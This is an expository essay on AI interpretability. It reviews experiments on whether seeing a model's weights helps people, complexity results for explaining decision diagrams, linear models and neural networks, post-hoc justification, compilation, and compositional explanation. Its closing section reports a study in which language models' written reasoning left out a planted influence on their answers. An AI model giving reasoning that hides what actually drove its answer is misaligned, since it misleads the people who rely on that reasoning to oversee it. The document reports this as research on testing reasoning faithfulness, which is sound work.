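*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested what people gain from seeing a model. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula. The first three experiments varied whether the formula used two features or eight, and whether participants saw its weights. The predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

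The simplest version of the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the formula's prediction before seeing it. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed best, while those who saw all eight weights guessed worse than people who saw no weights.

Being able to predict the formula's output did not lead people to use it better. In the first three experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature formula with its weights hidden. Both groups would have made better estimates by copying their formula's predictions.

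The experiments included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high. Surprisingly, in the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 participants and lower apartment prices, had the same result. The difference disappeared in the third, in which 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the formula.

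Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they warned some of the 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the error if they had not been warned, but made no significant difference among those who had.

These experiments tested members of the public on one linear formula, and experts might behave differently. The researchers, for example, knew which apartment would expose the formula's weakness because they could see how much it added for a bathroom, and they write that the fault would have been harder to find in a black box. Seeing the weights helped the researchers look for faults but did not help the participants, who were busy estimating prices.

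### Newer experiments

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, gave 280 people an additive model that predicted how many bicycles customers would rent in a given hour. Some saw a curve for each input, such as temperature. Of the participants who had to decide whether to rely on the model, 63.9% of those who saw the curves did so, compared with 60.2% of the others, a difference well within chance. Letting people adjust the predictions by up to 50 bicycles raised the share who relied on the model from 51.1% to 73.9%. People who saw the curves also made slightly smaller errors. This difference was not significant either, but the researchers calculate that reliably detecting an effect of that size would have required about 1,300 participants, so the curves may have helped a little.

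Being able to predict a system is also an imperfect sign of understanding it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify graphs of a changing quantity. Highlighting was meant to show the part of each graph that the AI's decision depended on, with its accuracy set at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted less well at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but even at 100% only some did much better than chance. Some participants predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

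Results for simple explanations vary with the task. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to tell which of two models was more accurate, though the simplest kind of explanation worked best. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), 30 people received explanations of an AI agent as decision trees, in ordinary language or as maps of important features. They liked the trees least and took longest to use them, but made fewer consecutive mistakes with them. The study suggests that a tree makes it easier to see why the last decision was wrong.

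*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason for the mixed results. It reanalysed two earlier studies and found that explanations improved people's decisions when they supplied information people lacked. In one study, all three kinds of explanation helped people spot deceptive texts. In the other, explanations added little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, which most readers can do unaided.

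Useful explanations don't have to come from an explicit model. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight sleep specialists to mark brief disturbances in recordings of patients' sleep, with suggestions from a neural network. In the study's "white-box" version, the specialists also saw the network's confidence and the signals that had contributed most to each suggestion. The "black-box" version used the same network without these explanations, which were computed after the network had made its suggestions. When the specialists used the white-box version to review their work, their median performance was about 30% better than with the black-box version, though the work took longer. The sample was small, but the participants were professionals doing their normal job.

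### How hard it is to compute an explanation

Computer scientists have also compared systems without involving human readers, by measuring how much work a computer must do to explain a decision. Suppose a bank awards an applicant 3 points for a steady job, 2 for savings, 2 for having no debts and 1 for a settled address, and approves the loan at 5 points. An applicant with a job, savings, debts and a settled address gets 6 points and the loan. One can ask several questions about this decision:

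- What is the smallest change that would reverse it? Losing the job is enough, because it leaves only 3 points.
- What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? The job and the savings guarantee 5 points, whatever the other answers are.
- If the bank knows only that someone has a job, how many of the possible applications would succeed? Six of the eight would, because the applicant needs either savings or freedom from debt.

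Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard such questions are for three kinds of system with yes-or-no inputs: neural networks, decision diagrams, and linear models like the bank's points system. A decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions in which branches can rejoin and no question appears twice on the same path. A decision tree is a decision diagram whose branches never rejoin.

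In the table, "fast" means the time grows only polynomially with the size of the system. For the other entries, nobody knows a fast method that always works, and most researchers believe none exists.

| Question | Decision diagram | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Whether given facts guarantee the decision | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
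| Smallest set of facts that guarantees it | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, probably harder still |
| Number of successful applications | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

These results largely support the common belief that diagrams and linear models are easier to explain than neural networks, but they don't rank diagrams against linear models. To find the smallest set of facts that guarantees a linear model's decision, a program sorts the facts by how much each one supports the decision and keeps the top few. In a diagram, the chosen facts must block every path to the opposite decision. A single fact may block many paths, and finding the smallest set that blocks them all is hard, even for a tree. The answers along the path taken through a tree also guarantee the decision, but that list may be longer than necessary.

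Counting is easier with a diagram, because a program can start at the end points and add up the successful cases as it works back to the first question. For a linear model, counting is like working out how many selections of luggage stay under a weight limit, which gets difficult when the weights are large and unrelated. A program can still approximate that count quickly, but it probably can't do the same for a neural network.

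Under a further assumption, Barceló and colleagues also show that finding the smallest change is harder for a certain class of networks with 36 layers than for the same class with six.

*Even-if Explanations* (2024) extends the comparison to changes that would *not* have altered a decision. The bank's applicant would still have got the loan if three of the four answers had been different, with no savings, no debts and no settled address. Finding the largest change that leaves the decision the same is again easier for diagrams and linear models than for networks.

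A hybrid system can lose this advantage. An explanation is of little use if it relies on impossible cases, such as a four-year-old with a pension, so engineers may add a neural network to judge which cases are realistic. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that once such a network is added, explaining a diagram or a linear model is, in general, as hard as explaining a neural network.

All these results concern the worst-case performance of computers. A program can quickly count the successful cases in a diagram far too large for a person to read. Barceló and colleagues offer a formal measure of interpretability to compare with people's intuitions, and do not claim that it is the right definition. A system that does well by this measure can quickly produce explanations of its decisions on request, which would satisfy many bank customers even if they could never simulate the system.

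### Justifying an answer afterwards

Engineers may want to obtain an explicit account from an opaque system that has already learned something useful, without starting again. One way is to add a reasoning program that justifies each answer. In a design that van Bekkum and colleagues describe, a learning system labels an image, and the reasoning program uses background knowledge to construct a reason for the label. They stress that this justification is unrelated to the learning system's inner workings.

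Suppose a network labels a photograph "hospital" because of a logo in the corner that appeared on many hospital photographs in its training data. A separate reasoning program then justifies the label using the beds and nurses in the picture and a stored rule that hospitals contain both. This justification is explicit, traceable and true, but the network would have given the same label to a photograph of a car park with that logo. The justification shows that the label is reasonable, and this kind of check can catch labels that contradict background knowledge. But it leaves out the logo, which caused the network to produce the label, so it doesn't help predict when the network will fail.

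Van Bekkum and colleagues also describe designs that explain a whole network instead of single answers. In one, a second network takes the inputs and outputs of the first and produces logical formulas that describe its behaviour. These formulas are more informative than justifications of single answers because they apply to new cases. But they can still misrepresent the mechanism while describing the behaviour correctly, as with ProPublica's formula for COMPAS.

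### Compiling a network into a diagram

Researchers in knowledge compilation, a field Darwiche has contributed to, translate a complex system into a form that makes questions about it easier to answer. If the translation is exact, the new form gives the same output for every input, which avoids Rudin's objection that explanations are sometimes wrong. The difficulty is that the new form can be very large.

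One example is a committee of 20 members that approves a proposal if more than half of them vote for it. A linear model can represent this rule with 20 equal weights. A decision diagram can branch on one member's vote at a time, with a separate node for each possible number of votes in favour so far. There is one possible count before the first vote, two before the second, and so on, so the diagram needs at most 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 branching nodes. A table of all possible votes would have more than a million rows.

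If each member's vote has a different weight and the weights are unrelated, every combination of earlier votes may give a different running total. The same method can then need up to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575 questions. A better compiler could merge many of these questions, but the results of Barceló and colleagues imply a limit. If a program could quickly turn every linear model into a diagram, the diagram could be used to count successful cases quickly, and counting them for linear models is #P-complete. The same reasoning applies to neural networks, where the hard problem is finding the smallest change that reverses a decision. So there is probably no fast compiler that works for every network, though particular networks may compile into small diagrams.

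Even a small diagram may be hard to understand if the conditions it checks mean nothing to a reader. The inputs of an image classifier are pixels, so a diagram compiled from one would check conditions such as whether pixel 4,071 is bright. It would therefore fail Lipton's test of decomposability.

Compilation also preserves the output a system gives for each input, but not the steps it takes to compute it. The committee's diagram goes through the votes one by one, whereas a network might add them all up in one step. This difference matters to an engineer who wants to know what will happen if further training changes some of the weights, but not to somebody who wants to know whether a bank's system ever rejects people because of their age.

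### Explanations that follow from the parts

Compositional interpretability is an attempt to explain a system's computation by giving each part a meaning and deriving the behaviour of the whole from those meanings. Duneau's question-answering systems allow this because they have a separate component for each word. A researcher can test a fragment such as "moved to the park" on its own and compare its effect with what the words mean.

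Duneau distinguishes a system built from parts that it combines by rule from one that only behaves as if it worked this way. The second kind may answer just as well, but researchers can't access its parts to examine them separately. Most large networks are of this second kind, if they combine parts at all. Building in the parts avoids the problem, but only for tasks whose structure is known beforehand.

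Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, start from a network that already exists and set a condition that any explanation of it should meet. They separate the network's structure, meaning its parts and connections, from what each part computes. An explanation assigns a human description I_S(f) to each part f of the structure. There is also a description I_C of what that part is observed to compute, written ⟦f⟧. The two have to agree:

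I_S(f) = I_C(⟦f⟧)

Category theorists say that a diagram with this property commutes, because both routes from the part to its description give the same result. Without this condition, a researcher could label a part "dog detector" because of its position in the network, even though it responds to grass.

A stricter requirement is that a reader can reconstruct each part's function from its description, to within a chosen error. This excludes descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which are true of every part.

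A two-part system shows why the requirement applies to the parts as well as the whole. The first part doubles a number and the second adds 3, so an input of 5 becomes 10 and then 13. Someone could explain the system as adding 1.5 in the first part and doubling in the second. This explanation gives the right output for every input, since 2(x + 1.5) = 2x + 3, but it predicts an intermediate value of 6.5 instead of 10. If an engineer removed the second part, the explanation would predict the wrong result. A compiled diagram or a justification constructed afterwards can have the same fault.

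Gauderis and colleagues argue that if the reader can reconstruct every part of a system, the behaviour of the whole follows. This is true when the reconstructions are exact, but when they are approximate, small errors can grow. An error of 0.01 in one part becomes an error of 1 if a later part multiplies its input by 100, so the error allowed in each part has to depend on how later parts amplify it.

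Many explanations can meet the condition, and Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest one that is accurate enough. They also propose searching for new ways to divide a network that leave its behaviour unchanged but make the parts simpler. For instance, a network that recognises animals and their colours may seem to mix the two tasks in every layer, while another division separates them completely. The designers chose where the layers begin and end, so the layers need not be the most meaningful parts.

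Length is different from intelligibility, though easier to measure. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the very short two-feature formula still overlooked the extra bathrooms. Whether a short compositional explanation helps people depends on their task, and researchers can find out only by testing the explanation on them.

### Proofs and written reasoning

An opaque system can also produce something explicit. In 2026, AI systems wrote mathematical proofs in formal languages. Each line has to follow from earlier lines or axioms by a fixed rule, and a fairly small program checks every step. A mathematician who trusts the checker doesn't need to trust the system that found the proof, or to know anything about its weights.

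In that respect the proof is more transparent than most explicit models, because it contains everything needed to establish its conclusion. But it doesn't show why the system tried one approach rather than another, or whether the system will succeed on the next problem. A hundred-thousand-line proof may also give a reader little idea of why the theorem is true, even if every line is correct. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one people meant to prove, since the checker can't.

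Few decisions outside mathematics can be checked this way. When a language model recommends surgery and writes out its reasoning, a doctor can examine each step, but no program can confirm that the steps include every relevant fact about the patient. The doctor may also want to know whether the reasoning led to the recommendation. Reasoning that supports the recommendation is weak evidence that it did, because a network can write a plausible argument for an answer it reached another way.

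One can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out an influence on its answer by adding an influence that should be irrelevant. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A, followed by a new question. The models chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. Both models are now old, and each successor has to be tested separately to find out how much its reasoning leaves out.

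Written reasoning can nevertheless be part of the mechanism. A language model that multiplies two long numbers step by step reads its earlier digits as it writes later ones, so the text serves as its memory. To find out whether a step matters, a researcher can change "the patient has asthma" to "the patient has no asthma" and let the model continue, much as Bush and colleagues edited the routes in the Sokoban agent. If the recommendation stays the same, the model may still have used the fact but taken it from somewhere else, such as the patient's original record.
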